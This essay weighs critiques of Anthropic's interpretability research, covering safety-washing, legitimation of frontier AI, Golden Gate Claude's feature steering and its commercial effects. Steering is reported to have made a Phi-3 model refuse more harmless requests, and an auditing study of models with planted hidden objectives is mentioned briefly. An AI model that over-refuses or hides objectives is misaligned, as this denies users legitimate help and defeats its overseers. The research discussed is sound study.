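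Interpretability research in general can also be defended as basic science. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford argues that AI urgently needs scientific theories, and that doing without them would be like structural engineers doing without models of wind shear. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 discussion that included Greenblatt and Nanda, one participant judged existing work far from useful but noted that a method can become useful by gradually becoming more powerful. A rule that every paper must beat the best existing tool would have stopped many methods before they could improve. The rule is more reasonable for a whole programme after several years, especially if the company running it presents it as safety work.

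### Curiosity as a rival explanation

Casper compared two explanations for the paper, safety-washing and practical safety work. He did not consider a third, that the researchers wanted to know how neural networks operate and chose experiments to find out. Safety-washing could therefore explain the paper better than practical safety work does and still be the wrong explanation.

Scientists driven by curiosity would have made nearly all the choices that Casper criticised. They would look at what activates each feature, change some features to see what happened, and put off comparisons with fine-tuning because they would learn little from them about how the model works. A team that cared only about safety might have done the same at this stage. Templeton and colleagues write that when Anthropic had shown only that SAEs worked on a tiny model, a major concern was that the method might not scale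 up and so could not contribute to safety in practice. There was little point in comparing it with other ways of fixing large models until somebody knew that it worked on large models.

The missing comparisons are weak evidence that the team was working for show. Suppose that a team working for show would leave them out roughly 90% of the time, and a team of curious scientists 80% of the time. A reader who began with a 10% suspicion that the team was working for show should then raise it to about 11%. The same paper is much stronger evidence that Anthropic had not yet shown that SAEs were useful for safety.

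Curiosity explains why the team asked the questions it did, but not why the company presented the answers as progress on safety. A physicist does nothing wrong by studying turbulence because it fascinates her, but her employer overstates the work if it advertises it as a way to prevent plane crashes. If curiosity is the right explanation, Anthropic may have chosen its research honestly and still oversold it. This explanation would answer Casper's suspicion about the agenda, but not his complaints about sweeping claims and promotional posts.

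### Evidence that could tell them apart

The motives can be told apart when a choice would serve one at the expense of another. A company working for show would likely avoid tests that might embarrass it and lose interest in problems too technical to impress outsiders, while curious researchers would likely keep working on those problems. A team focused on practical safety would likely drop an elegant method when a dull one works better.

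Some of Anthropic's conduct after May 2024 does not fit well with the view that its research is for show. In its Circuits Updates for July 2024, Chris Olah described "The Next Five Hurdles" for the field. The team asked readers to treat such notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and said it was unlikely to write papers about some of them. These notes could help other researchers but would do little to impress the public. After finding promising examples of steering, Anthropic also ran quantitative tests of whether steering reliably changed a model's behaviour and whether it damaged the model's other abilities. Scher had asked for much the same thing, and a company that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to risk a bad result. The bridge demonstration that followed the paper supports the view that the research is for show, since it did far more to entertain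 people than to answer Casper. None of this evidence is decisive, because researchers can be sincere while their employer publicises whatever looks best.

Researchers outside Anthropic also worked on SAEs. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that his team at Google DeepMind had spent most of 2024 on them. It had tried to improve what he called mediocre measures of how well an SAE reconstructs a model in an interpretable way, and he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of the year. His team made a similar choice to Anthropic's without sharing in its publicity, which suggests that many researchers honestly expected more from SAEs than they got. The comparison is imperfect because Google DeepMind also gains some reputation from such research.

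His account also supports Casper's standard, though not Casper's suspicion. In another example from the talk, the method that worked was to take the difference between a model's activity on two prompts, which needs no SAE. Researchers who never compare their tools with such simple methods may spend months improving a number that has little to do with what they want to know, so practical tests are valuable even to someone who cares only about understanding.

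The most direct evidence would be Anthropic's internal records of how the team chose its projects. These could show whether staff dropped a useful but dull experiment for a striking one, or whether press plans influenced which features they studied. They might equally show researchers debating technical questions such as superposition without considering the press.

### Later positions

In October 2024, Casper asked in the next post in the series whether mechanistic interpretability was about to be practically useful. He was more hopeful than in May. He gave a 60% chance that the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI would fix a harmful behaviour in a way that could compete with fine-tuning, up from the 25% he had given a similar achievement before. He still thought Anthropic's May paper had been somewhat overhyped. But he had begun to wonder whether he should have worried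 less about interpretability failing and more about how companies would use it if it succeeded. He expected safety-washing and secrecy to make that use hard for outsiders to monitor.

Casper also kept working with the people he had criticised. He co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with many others, including Nanda and Anthropic's Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey. This does not settle the argument about motive, but it suggests that he took the team seriously as scientists.

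On 17 March 2025, Casper posted "A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability". He probably had in mind *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a planted-fault exercise of the kind Amodei describes, which Anthropic had released four days earlier. The exercise came within the year that Leong had allowed, and unlike a hand-picked feature, it gave the investigators a task they could fail. In a comment under his post, Casper guessed that identifying such a fault was 80% of the challenge. He assumed that in real life developers could and would fix it by training the model further on difficult cases, so he saw more promise in interpretability for finding faults than for repairing them.

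In June 2025, Manifold resolved "no" on whether anyone would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten items on Casper's list by late May, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The question's author presumed that nobody had and invited objections before closing it, so this was not a thorough search. Three items had already been accomplished, so success required five more. If the author was right, the whole field failed to reach eight items in a year, which makes difficulty a more likely reason than showmanship for the items' absence from Anthropic's paper.

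Researchers still disagree about how to approach interpretability. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a debate between Nanda's "pragmatic" approach, which starts from measurable safety tasks, and the "ambitious" approach that Leo Gao defends, which seeks a full understanding of neural networks from the bottom up. The post argues that both are partly right. As long as informed people outside Anthropic defend the ambitious approach on its merits, Anthropic's past preference for it is poor evidence of insincerity.

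Casper had moved on to a broader complaint by then. In discussing his post of 23 March 2025, which presented AI safety as a never-ending challenge for institutions, he wrote that frontier companies gave technical alignment (making models behave as intended) more attention than its usefulness justified. He thought that developers were more likely than not already good enough at it, and that most people working on interpretability acted as though solving the technical problem would be enough to make AI safe. He added that progress on alignment speeds up AI development and makes misuse a more pressing danger. On this view, interpretability could pass every practical test he had set in 2024 and still distract companies from the institutions that safety depends on.

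## The view that the research legitimises frontier development

Casper later worried that good interpretability research might distract AI companies from problems that no technical method can solve. Other critics think it can do harm more directly, by making a company that builds frontier models look like a decent place to work and one that officials can safely leave alone. These critics have to show that the research changed what recruits or officials did, and that those changes made AI more dangerous.

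Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at the AI Safety Camp programme, made this case in a 2025 essay about the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic. The essay is mostly about their part in building ever larger models, with only a few paragraphs on interpretability. By Ellen's figures, Amodei's team at OpenAI made its GPT models 1,000 times larger within three years and used 10,000 times as much computing power. Meanwhile, OpenAI promoted Olah's interpretability work on its homepage. Ellen complains that people around Olah offered interpretability as the answer to AI models' opacity while their colleagues were making the models more opaque by enlarging them. He calls this "tractability-washing", Liron Shapira's term for making a problem look more solvable than it is.

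In Ellen's view, the harm was that people who feared AI no longer knew whom to oppose. Many of them offered their support because trusted safety researchers had built the models. The danger would have been plain if engineers at Meta who openly wanted faster progress had built the same models.

Ellen says he isn't necessarily against Olah's research, only against how others promoted it. His complaint is partly that they overstated it by suggesting that understanding will catch up with the models, which he thinks is false. He says researchers had only mapped small parts of a network on artificially narrow inputs, and that even a complete map would leave out the effects of people acting on a model's answers. His claim about how far researchers had got is now too strong, because Anthropic has since used interpretability to audit models before release. But finding some faults in today's models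 doesn't show that understanding is catching up with them.

### What draws researchers to Anthropic

An engineer who worries about AI might study its risks at a university, campaign for stricter laws or leave the field. If a frontier developer has a respected interpretability team, she can also join the developer and regard the job as safety work. Ellen saw the subject's appeal at AI Safety Camp in 2021, when a wave of interpretability teams joined and he supported them because he thought the research was cool.

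He also criticises 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, for continuing to recommend Anthropic to talented engineers. A reader pointed out that its job board seemed to list only those Anthropic jobs with at least a vague connection to safety. Ellen accepted the correction in a footnote but replied that Anthropic can move people from safety work to products or to making models more capable. The correction matters because someone who takes an interpretability job on this advice isn't training frontier models. If such moves were common, much of Ellen's criticism would still hold, but he doesn't say how many people have made one.

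Anthropic uses its research to recruit. In April 2024 it included a notice headed "Open Roles in Mechanistic Interpretability", signed by Olah and four colleagues, among the technical notes in its Circuits Updates. One reader has recalled clicking on a published feature and seeing a job advertisement, though this is only an anecdote. University departments advertise to their readers too, and there is nothing sinister in it. Anthropic's notices fill interpretability jobs, so the critics need evidence that the research also fills other jobs, or that it quiets people who would have opposed the company.

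Amodei told Lex Fridman that interpretability often drew recruits to Anthropic. His remark is the best evidence that the attraction is real, since he was in a position to know and was describing it as a competitive advantage. But he didn't say what those recruits went on to do, or whether they would have come anyway for the pay, the computing power or the company's stated mission.

These attractions are hard to separate. A researcher who wants to look inside Claude usually has to go to Anthropic, so for her the appeal of interpretability is largely access to the company's computers. Interpretability also overlaps with the mission. Some people would say they joined for "the mission" and others for "the interpretability team" and mean the same thing, because the team convinced them that the mission was sincere.

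Anthropic's recruiters could learn more from how researchers' choices changed when rivals set up their own interpretability teams. Suppose 8 in 10 interpretability researchers with offers from both Anthropic and a rival chose Anthropic before the rival had such a team, and only 5 in 10 did afterwards. If the figure for other engineers stayed at 6 in 10, pay and mission could hardly explain the change. Nobody appears to have published such figures, or figures on how long people who joined Anthropic for the interpretability work stay.

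The number of people who joined Anthropic because of its interpretability research would overstate the research's effect on frontier development. Suppose that Anthropic hires 30 people who worry about AI and would not have applied without the interpretability programme. Ten work on interpretability and 20 help to train frontier models. If 12 of those 20 would otherwise have trained frontier models for a competitor, the programme has added only 8 people to frontier development. It has also brought the company ten interpretability researchers, some of whom would have done similar work elsewhere.

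The 12 who would have joined a competitor may even count in the programme's favour. One reader replied to Ellen that if people who worry about AI refuse to build it, people who worry less will build it instead, and he thought this would be a larger effect than any slowing of progress. The argument is serious, but it assumes that worried employees influence what their company does. If eight worried engineers train a model exactly as eight others would have, the model is no safer.

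They may also have become less likely to criticise it. An employee of a private company usually owns shares in it, likes her colleagues and hears its side of every dispute. A commenter on Ellen's essay said he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval or become biased in the company's favour in what he thought and said. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to taking a job there.

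In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 described a way of guarding against this. Before joining, and again when new issues arose, they had written down events that would make them resign. Their examples included a severe or wilful violation of Anthropic's safety policy and misleading the public about it. They had also committed not to treat their pay or pledged donations as reasons to stay or keep quiet. Such promises have some value, especially from someone willing to mention them in public, but they are less useful to outsiders, who can't see the full list or tell whether the company has crossed a line. After Anthropic later rewrote the policy, another reader asked why the change wasn't grounds for resigning and what would be.

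### The memo that called the black box solved

The clearest case of someone using interpretability to reassure officials came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, not Anthropic. In a 2023 letter on AI policy, the firm told the US president that advocates of safety guidelines often call AI models black boxes, but that recent advances "have resolved this issue". According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. The firm later used the same sentence in written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models.

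One of the firm's partners told the US Senate much the same. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, submitted to a forum on AI risk on 6 December, Casado (2023) wrote that advances by the industry "have now solved" the black-box problem. He was opposing restrictions on open-source AI, and he compared publishing a program's code to peer review, because thousands of people can search it for flaws. The claim is important to his argument because, if true, it would defeat the obvious objection that nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads code, so thousands of people could search them and find very little.

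They had not solved it, and some of those responsible have said so. If Anyone Builds It reports that Casado, when pressed, admitted the statement was untrue. Carmack said that he had not proofread the letter and that the claim was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Neel Nanda thought almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. The page's writers know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to tell either government about the mistake. The writers strongly oppose frontier development and have reason to make the episode look bad, but Casado's statement is public and makes the claim plainly.

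It is much less clear whether Anthropic contributed to the mistake. Casper suspected that its publicity had, but the paper he was reviewing came out in May 2024, months after the letter and the Senate statement, so it cannot have misled Andreessen Horowitz. When the firm made its claim, Anthropic had reported success with SAEs only on a one-layer model. That result may have been among the "recent advances" the firm had in mind, but Casado did not name Anthropic or any particular advance in his statement.

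Anthropic also had little to gain from it. The firm was defending models whose weights anyone can download, whereas Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. The firm was also attacking people who favour safety guidelines, and Anthropic often sides with them. If the firm did rely on Anthropic's work, it used the work to make other companies' models respectable. The research is still open to the charge of legitimation, because anyone can cite a published result, and good interpretability research can therefore lend respectability to developers who do none themselves.

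Anthropic's researchers went on describing the problem as unsolved even after they had a much stronger result, which would have made a bolder claim easier to believe. Olah told TIME in May 2024 that really understanding these systems "would require a lot of progress", and he told the New York Times that many other challenges lay ahead. Anthropic said in its announcement that the discovery "could, in future" help to make models safer, and that people still mostly treat AI models as black boxes. In 2025 Anthropic conceded that its newer method captured only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short and simple prompts. These statements came after the memo, so they can't show what the firm might have heard from Anthropic before writing it.

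A legislator who followed the news could have learned the same. Kevin Roose covered the May 2024 paper for the New York Times in *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, and wrote that not even the people who build these systems really know how they work.

Casper proposed that researchers "write defensively" to make their claims harder for people with an agenda to misuse. He admitted that this would be annoying and might not be worth it. In some cases it takes little effort. "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" could become "Some of the features that sparse autoencoders find in a large model are interpretable, but much of the model remains unexplained". The longer version would help a busy official who reads only the summary, but it would not stop a firm from asserting, without citing any paper, that the problem has been solved.

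It seems fair to hold a laboratory responsible for what a careful reader would conclude from its words, but not for what an investment firm with its own aims says about the whole field. If the laboratory learns that someone has misled a government about its subject, it also has a duty to correct the mistake, because it knows the truth and can do so easily. By Ellen's account, Anthropic's policy staff were already lobbying in American and British government circles around this time, and they could have written a short letter to the Lords committee in an afternoon.

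It is also unclear whether the claim changed any official's mind. Some of the Lords committee's conclusions, as summarised in SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), would have pleased Andreessen Horowitz. The committee thought that the British government had come to focus too much on a narrow idea of AI safety and should do more to seize AI's opportunities. It also warned that large companies might capture their regulators. But the firm had also argued for open models on grounds of competition and academic freedom, so the committee could have been persuaded by those arguments, or by other people's, without believing that anyone had solved the black-box problem.

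More recently, an American official used the opacity of Anthropic's models against the company. MINT Research (2026) describes a four-page memo dated 2 March that the government used to justify blacklisting Anthropic. In it, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, warned that Anthropic could alter the model's behaviour during military operations and that the department "would be forced to operate a black box". By then Anthropic had been publishing interpretability research for just over four years, but this had evidently not convinced him that anyone could see inside Claude. The memo is weak evidence of what officials believe, though, because Michael wrote it during a dispute and after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. A judge later called the justification "slim" and voided the blacklist.

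Interpretability researchers have a reason to tell governments that the problem is still open, because a field is more likely to get public money if its problem seems important and unsolved. In Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, a submission to the US government, academic researchers wrote that AI systems are currently black boxes and that interpretability is the key to American leadership in AI.

### The promise that understanding will come in time

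Researchers who want funding also benefit from saying that they are making progress. Ellen's idea of tractability-washing is more useful here than the Andreessen Horowitz memo, because a legislator who doesn't think the problem is solved may still put off a vote if they think researchers will solve it before the technology becomes dangerous.

In May 2024, Olah told the New York Times that many challenges remained, but added that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". He had good reason to think so, since nobody had known whether SAEs would work on a large model. But even with his caveats, the remark would reassure an official who wanted to know whether safety research could keep up. Amodei's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027 is even more reassuring because it includes a date.

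Ellen's account of Anthropic's lobbying shows how such reassurance might affect a law. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. Anthropic objected to letting the state enforce this before any harm had occurred, and preferred to hold companies liable after a catastrophe. It argued that the industry had no settled best practices and that developers were still doing "original scientific research" to find them. Anthropic gave the amended bill lukewarm support, and the governor then vetoed it. Ellen replies that other industries do have good practices. A medical device maker must define who will use the device, where and for what, then test it under those conditions and satisfy a regulator before selling it.

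Nothing in Ellen's account shows that Anthropic cited interpretability against the bill, and its methods would have been just as immature if it had never hired Olah. The research could still have made the argument easier to accept. People who hear that the science is too young for strict rules are likely to ask when it will be ready, and a well-known research programme gives them reason to think it will be soon. The same immaturity can support the opposite policy, since a government might reasonably forbid anyone to release a powerful model until somebody can check it for hidden faults. Amodei's essay contains all the facts an official would need for that argument, although he called for disclosure rules and limits on chip exports instead.

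So officials hear from Anthropic's publicity both that nobody understands these systems and that a serious company is working on it. The first message should make them more cautious and the second less cautious, and finding out which has more effect requires evidence. In a survey experiment, researchers could show some legislative staff an account of how little anyone understands AI models, show others the same account followed by one of Anthropic's interpretability results, and ask both groups whether developers should need a licence. If support for licensing were 60% in the first group and 50% in the second, critics would have solid evidence for this part of their case. If the figures were the same, critics would have to look for another way the research influences officials.

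Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of critical systems, criticised Anthropic in 2026 for what she called a "veneer of safety". Her criticism concerned the company's safety policy as a whole, not its interpretability research or whether that research is sound. The research becomes relevant if it helps make the rest of the policy convincing. An official who trusts Anthropic because it studies its models carefully is assuming that it will also act carefully. That is a poor inference, because Anthropic can publish an excellent paper on Claude's internal workings without delaying a single release, and can later change its policy without affecting the paper's quality.

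### Whether frontier models would be built anyway

The employee who had written down reasons to resign also disagreed with Ellen's whole picture. They called the essay one-sided and uncharitable, disputed many of its factual claims and said they lacked the time for a detailed answer. They thought they and Ellen disagreed on basic questions, such as whether any of Anthropic's published safety work, including interpretability, was important, and whether making money could help a company make AI safer. Some of what they knew was not public. Readers can't check this reply, so it is weak evidence, but the employee identified the disagreement correctly.

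A fuller defence holds that without Anthropic, other companies would still build frontier models but would study them less. On this view, an engineer who declined to join Anthropic, or a legislator who distrusted it, would do little except strengthen less careful developers.

Ellen denies that these models were inevitable. Relying on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, he writes that executives at Google and Meta declined to invest heavily in large language models until ChatGPT succeeded. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received a billion dollars for such an uncertain project. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and he gives Amodei's team much of the blame. The Anthropic employee does not consider Hao a reliable source on Anthropic, but this part of her reporting mostly concerns other companies.

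Even if all of this is right, it is evidence about the years before ChatGPT. According to Hao, Google, Meta and Chinese companies rushed to invest once ChatGPT had shown that people wanted such a product. The case that a few people made a large difference is therefore strong for the founders' work at OpenAI but much weaker for an engineer who joins Anthropic now, because several other companies would carry on without Anthropic.

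But the interpretability programme shouldn't be judged by what a single recruit changes. One engineer who stays away doesn't delay frontier development, but if published research brings in 300 people over several years, their combined absence might delay it, even though each of them could truthfully say that their own decision made no difference. Ellen's critics are right about the engineer deciding whether to apply, but that doesn't settle whether Anthropic's research has been good for the world.

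To make their case, critics have to show that the programme changed decisions or rules that would otherwise have stayed the same, and that frontier development became faster or less restrained as a result. Defenders have to show that competitors would have built similar models about as soon but studied them less. It is hard to show that they would have studied them less, because Google DeepMind has its own interpretability team and there is little evidence that rivals took up the subject only because Anthropic did. If rivals would study their models nearly as well anyway, Anthropic's presence at the frontier adds little understanding.

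Both sides also need some idea of how much the research reduces the danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10% without the programme, and that the knowledge it produces cuts this by a twentieth, to 9.5%. If legitimation then raises the risk by 3%, to about 9.8%, the programme has still done good overall. It has done harm if the increase is 8%, which brings the risk to about 10.3%. The two effects cancel at an increase of a little over 5%. The answer therefore depends as much on the value of the research as on its influence over recruits and officials.

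Ellen hardly discusses the research's value for safety. He says that his essay isn't balanced and that he skips the details of technical safety work because they matter little. He doubts that anyone can ever control artificial general intelligence well enough to keep it safe. If he is right, the research barely reduces the danger, and it does more harm than good if it legitimises frontier development even slightly. Someone who expects interpretability to detect a deceptive model before its release could accept everything he says about recruits and still think the programme worthwhile. Much of the apparent dispute over Anthropic's influence is therefore about whether interpretability will work.

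People can also value the research highly and still object to where it happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that frontier development should stop, call themselves fans of interpretability and once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it. They guess that the field has come between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way it needs to go. They particularly admired a 2024 demonstration by Transluce, an independent research laboratory. A small public model from Meta had claimed that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce found strong activity in parts of the model associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, which made sense of the mistake, since 9.11 comes after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model gave the right answer.

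Work like Transluce's doesn't legitimise hiring by frontier developers, because the people who do it don't build frontier models. But Transluce could only study a model whose weights it had, and the most important faults may appear first in models whose developers don't release the weights. Critics who accept this could ask Anthropic to let independent researchers examine Claude's internals, instead of asking it to stop its research. Researchers could then study a frontier model without joining the company building it.

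## Does interpretability win attention and customers?

For 24 hours in May 2024, anyone could talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude whose internal activity Anthropic's researchers had altered. It attracted attention to the research from well beyond the field, and five months later the company measured how well the technique behind it worked. It is harder to find out whether such attention has brought in any customers.

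### Turning up the bridge

The bridge feature came from the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) explains that the team used activity from the model's middle layer, so the features describe its state about halfway through its computation. One of the millions of features became active when Claude read a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. The response to pictures is important because a feature that responded only to text might represent a phrase rather than the bridge.

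Researchers turn a feature up by "clamping" it, which means holding it at an artificially high value whatever the model is processing. Clamping works on any text, including text that doesn't mention a bridge, unlike the sentence in the earlier toy example. The "bridge" feature has a strength of 0 on a question about pancakes, and clamping it at 30 adds (18, 24, 0) to the model's activity on every token. The later layers still receive the numbers for pancakes, so the model tends to answer the question and work the bridge into its answer.

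Visitors to Anthropic's chat site clicked on a Golden Gate logo and asked the model whatever they liked. Most of its replies mentioned the bridge, relevant or not. Anthropic said that if a user asked how to spend $10, the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would tell one about a car eager to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day, and if asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably describe the bridge. The company warned that the model might behave in unexpected and "even jarring" ways.

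A developer could get similar answers by changing the text Claude reads or its weights, both of which steering leaves unchanged. The developer could add an instruction to every conversation telling Claude to pretend to be a bridge, which requires no knowledge of what happens inside the model. Or the developer could fine-tune Claude, changing its weights by training it further on suitable examples. Anthropic described the product of fine-tuning as a new black box that tweaks the behaviour of the old one.

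Anthropic openly intended the demonstration to publicize the research, saying it wanted to let people see the impact interpretability could have. It called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activity, and said that finding and altering features in the model made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work. It added that the same technique could change the strength of features related to dangerous code, criminal activity or deception, and that with further research it might help make models safer.

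The choice of feature helped attract attention. Anthropic wrote in its plain-language account of the research that the small model it studied in 2023 had features for uppercase text, DNA sequences and surnames in citations. Clamping the surname feature could have made the same scientific point, but few people would have spent long talking to a model that kept bringing up citations.

Users liked Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, recalled "hilarious conversations" that they shared widely on social media. The demonstration also gave other researchers an experiment they wanted to repeat. Louapre works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, and was trying to reproduce the demonstration with such models a year and a half after Anthropic had taken it offline.

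### From a causal effect to reliable control

Golden Gate Claude is good evidence that the feature can cause the model to talk about the bridge. Users could give the ordinary and altered models the same prompt and get different answers. The two models had the same weights and differed only in the strength of the feature, so that difference must explain the change. The change also matched the feature's label. A random disturbance of the same size might have produced nonsense, but it is very unlikely to have produced a love story about a bridge.

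The Golden Gate Claude demonstration is poor evidence that Anthropic could control the model. Useful control would change one kind of answer and leave the rest alone, but Golden Gate Claude was funny because it brought the bridge into unrelated answers. When asked how to spend $10, for example, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. "Surgical" fairly describes how the researchers changed the model's activity, but not how that change affected its answers.

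Such side effects could be serious with a safety-related feature. If developers turned down a feature for dangerous code, for example, the model might stop writing malicious programs but also stop warning programmers about flaws in their own code.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) measured these side effects. The researchers took 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from the same model and set each to nine strengths between −20 and 20, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. At each setting, they asked the model multiple-choice questions on general and biomedical knowledge, on nine kinds of social bias, and on abortion and immigration. They asked each question ten times and calculated how often the model chose each answer.

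Between −5 and 5 the model kept most of its knowledge. Outside that range its accuracy fell sharply, sometimes until it was unusable. To the researchers' surprise, the same range was safe for all 29 features. Within it, steering often changed the answers that a feature's label suggested, but it changed others too:

| Feature, raised from −5 to 5 | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10% |
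| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Feature specific to immigration | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |

A developer who wanted a less biased model might have turned up the "gender bias awareness" feature and made the model more biased. The researchers point out that a label describes which texts activate a feature, and the feature may not push the model's answers in the direction the label suggests. In the table's last two rows, the abortion feature changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the immigration feature did, although the abortion feature did not appear to respond to text about immigration.

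Two features did better. Raising the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature from 0 to 5 lowered the model's age-bias score by 17% and its disability-bias score by 7%, without reducing its accuracy on the bias questions. A neutrality feature reduced all nine kinds of bias, though it may have slightly reduced accuracy. These effects are useful, but the Golden Gate Claude demo would not have revealed them.

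Anthropic concluded that steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to make targeted changes. In a few preliminary experiments on abortion and immigration, ordinary written instructions did about as well as steering, both at changing the intended answers and at leaving others alone. That result was more damaging commercially, because anyone can write an instruction for free, while steering requires a developer to train an SAE and then edit the model's activity whenever it runs. On this evidence, a customer in 2024 had no reason to pay for steering.

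The evaluation doesn't prove that steering will always disappoint. It covered 29 features out of millions, and it altered the model's processing both when it read the user's question and when it wrote its reply, which may have blurred the results. The researchers suggested several refinements, such as changing one feature only when another is active.

Work on another model found similar side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an attempt to control when Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft language model, refuses requests. Steering made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model didn't refuse any of the test questions, so steering had evidently damaged abilities unrelated to refusal. Feature labels have also continued to attract criticism. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates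 on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined Anthropic's claims to understand and control models through features. The title gives an example of the kind of mistake they had in mind, a feature labeled "coffee" that also activates on coffins.

### Headlines since 2024

The New York Times and TIME also interviewed Olah about the paper behind the bridge, and WIRED ran a feature titled "AI Is a Black Box. Anthropic Figured Out a Way to Look Inside", which is listed in the bibliography of Gwern Branwen's *‘Anthropic’ directory*. The subtitle, which said the researchers had "caught a glimpse", was closer to what Templeton and colleagues had shown. But a manager who saw only the title would have learned that AI models are mysterious and that Anthropic had done something about it, which was excellent free advertising for the company.

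Stories about Anthropic's strategy increasingly mentioned its interpretability research in 2025, the year Amodei announced his plan to gain a commercial advantage from it. VentureBeat discussed the research that summer, and Kahn mentioned it in his long Fortune article in December. In these stories, the research appeared as a possible reason to trust a supplier, not only as a curiosity.

By 2026 the novelty of interpretability showed signs of wearing off. *J-Space* opens with a joke about Anthropic's repeated announcements that it could read Claude's thoughts, which only works if readers remember those announcements. Journalists could also find interpretability stories at other companies, as the Hindustan Times did in October with Cammarata's work at Goodfire, so Anthropic now has to share the attention for a subject it did much to popularize.

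Press coverage can help a company attract recruits or reassure officials even if it brings in no customers. But it is a commercial asset in the ordinary sense only if it reaches people who buy AI.

Anthropic's prospectus describes one way interpretability might win customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company as calling individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", sales jargon for a large group of people from whom a few big customers will eventually come. Someone who finds Claude valuable at home recommends it at work, where a team adopts it and later the whole organisation does.

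Golden Gate Claude could have helped at the start of this process, since it brought curious people to the site where Anthropic offers its ordinary models. But the process described in the prospectus depends on people who "experience Claude's value firsthand", and a model that brings up the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer has little value at work. A visitor who came to try it would have had to keep using the ordinary Claude and then persuade an employer to buy it. Anthropic could check its records to see how many more accounts than usual people opened during those 24 hours, and how many of those people later used Claude through an employer. Only the later use would be evidence of sales, since a temporary jump in visits shows only attention.

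### What customers pay for

According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 for Anthropic over the twelve months to September 2026. Of these, more than 1,900 brought in over $1 million, and about 250 over $10 million. Revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, about 12 times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier.

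Much of this growth came from businesses that already used Claude. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which roughly means that its customers from a year ago now spend nine times as much. If that figure and the growth in total revenue cover comparable customers and periods, about three-quarters of current revenue comes from businesses that were already customers a year ago. These firms know from experience what Claude can do, so publicity about its internals is unlikely to explain why they spend so much more. That publicity could still have influenced their original choice of supplier, when they knew less about Claude.

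Anthropic's largest customers probably rely least on publicity, because companies of that size can test models themselves. The New Republic reports that two of them, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

Analysts mostly attribute Anthropic's sales to its product. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) identifies Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, as its main protection against competitors. PitchBook credits the tool with 54% of the business market for AI coding and at least $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue. Customers have built it into their compliance procedures and their automated systems for testing and releasing software, so replacing it would take much more than switching to another model. That difficulty of switching lasts, whereas PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in 6 to 12 months.

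The third quarter of 2026 provides a rough test of whether research publicity affects revenue, because Anthropic published its results on Claude's global workspace in July. Rijo's figures imply that revenue grew by 144% between the first quarter and the second. It grew by only 47% between the second and the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to models that compared less well with OpenAI's in practical use, and to customers' concerns about how long Anthropic kept their data. He expected sales to recover because Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was better. The test is weak, since revenue might have grown even more slowly without the July paper. But if interpretability news had a large effect on sales, that quarter would have been a good time to see it.

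### Internal signals inside the product

Interpretability could also earn money without customers hearing about it, by making Claude cheaper or better, and probes are a promising way to do this. Suppose a company uses a second AI model to check every conversation for dangerous requests, which adds 20% to its computing costs. A probe adds almost nothing because it uses activity the main model has already produced. If the probe clears 95% of conversations and only the rest go to the second model, the added cost falls to about 1%. The saving is worthwhile only if the probe rarely clears a dangerous conversation, so the company would also have to measure how often that happens.

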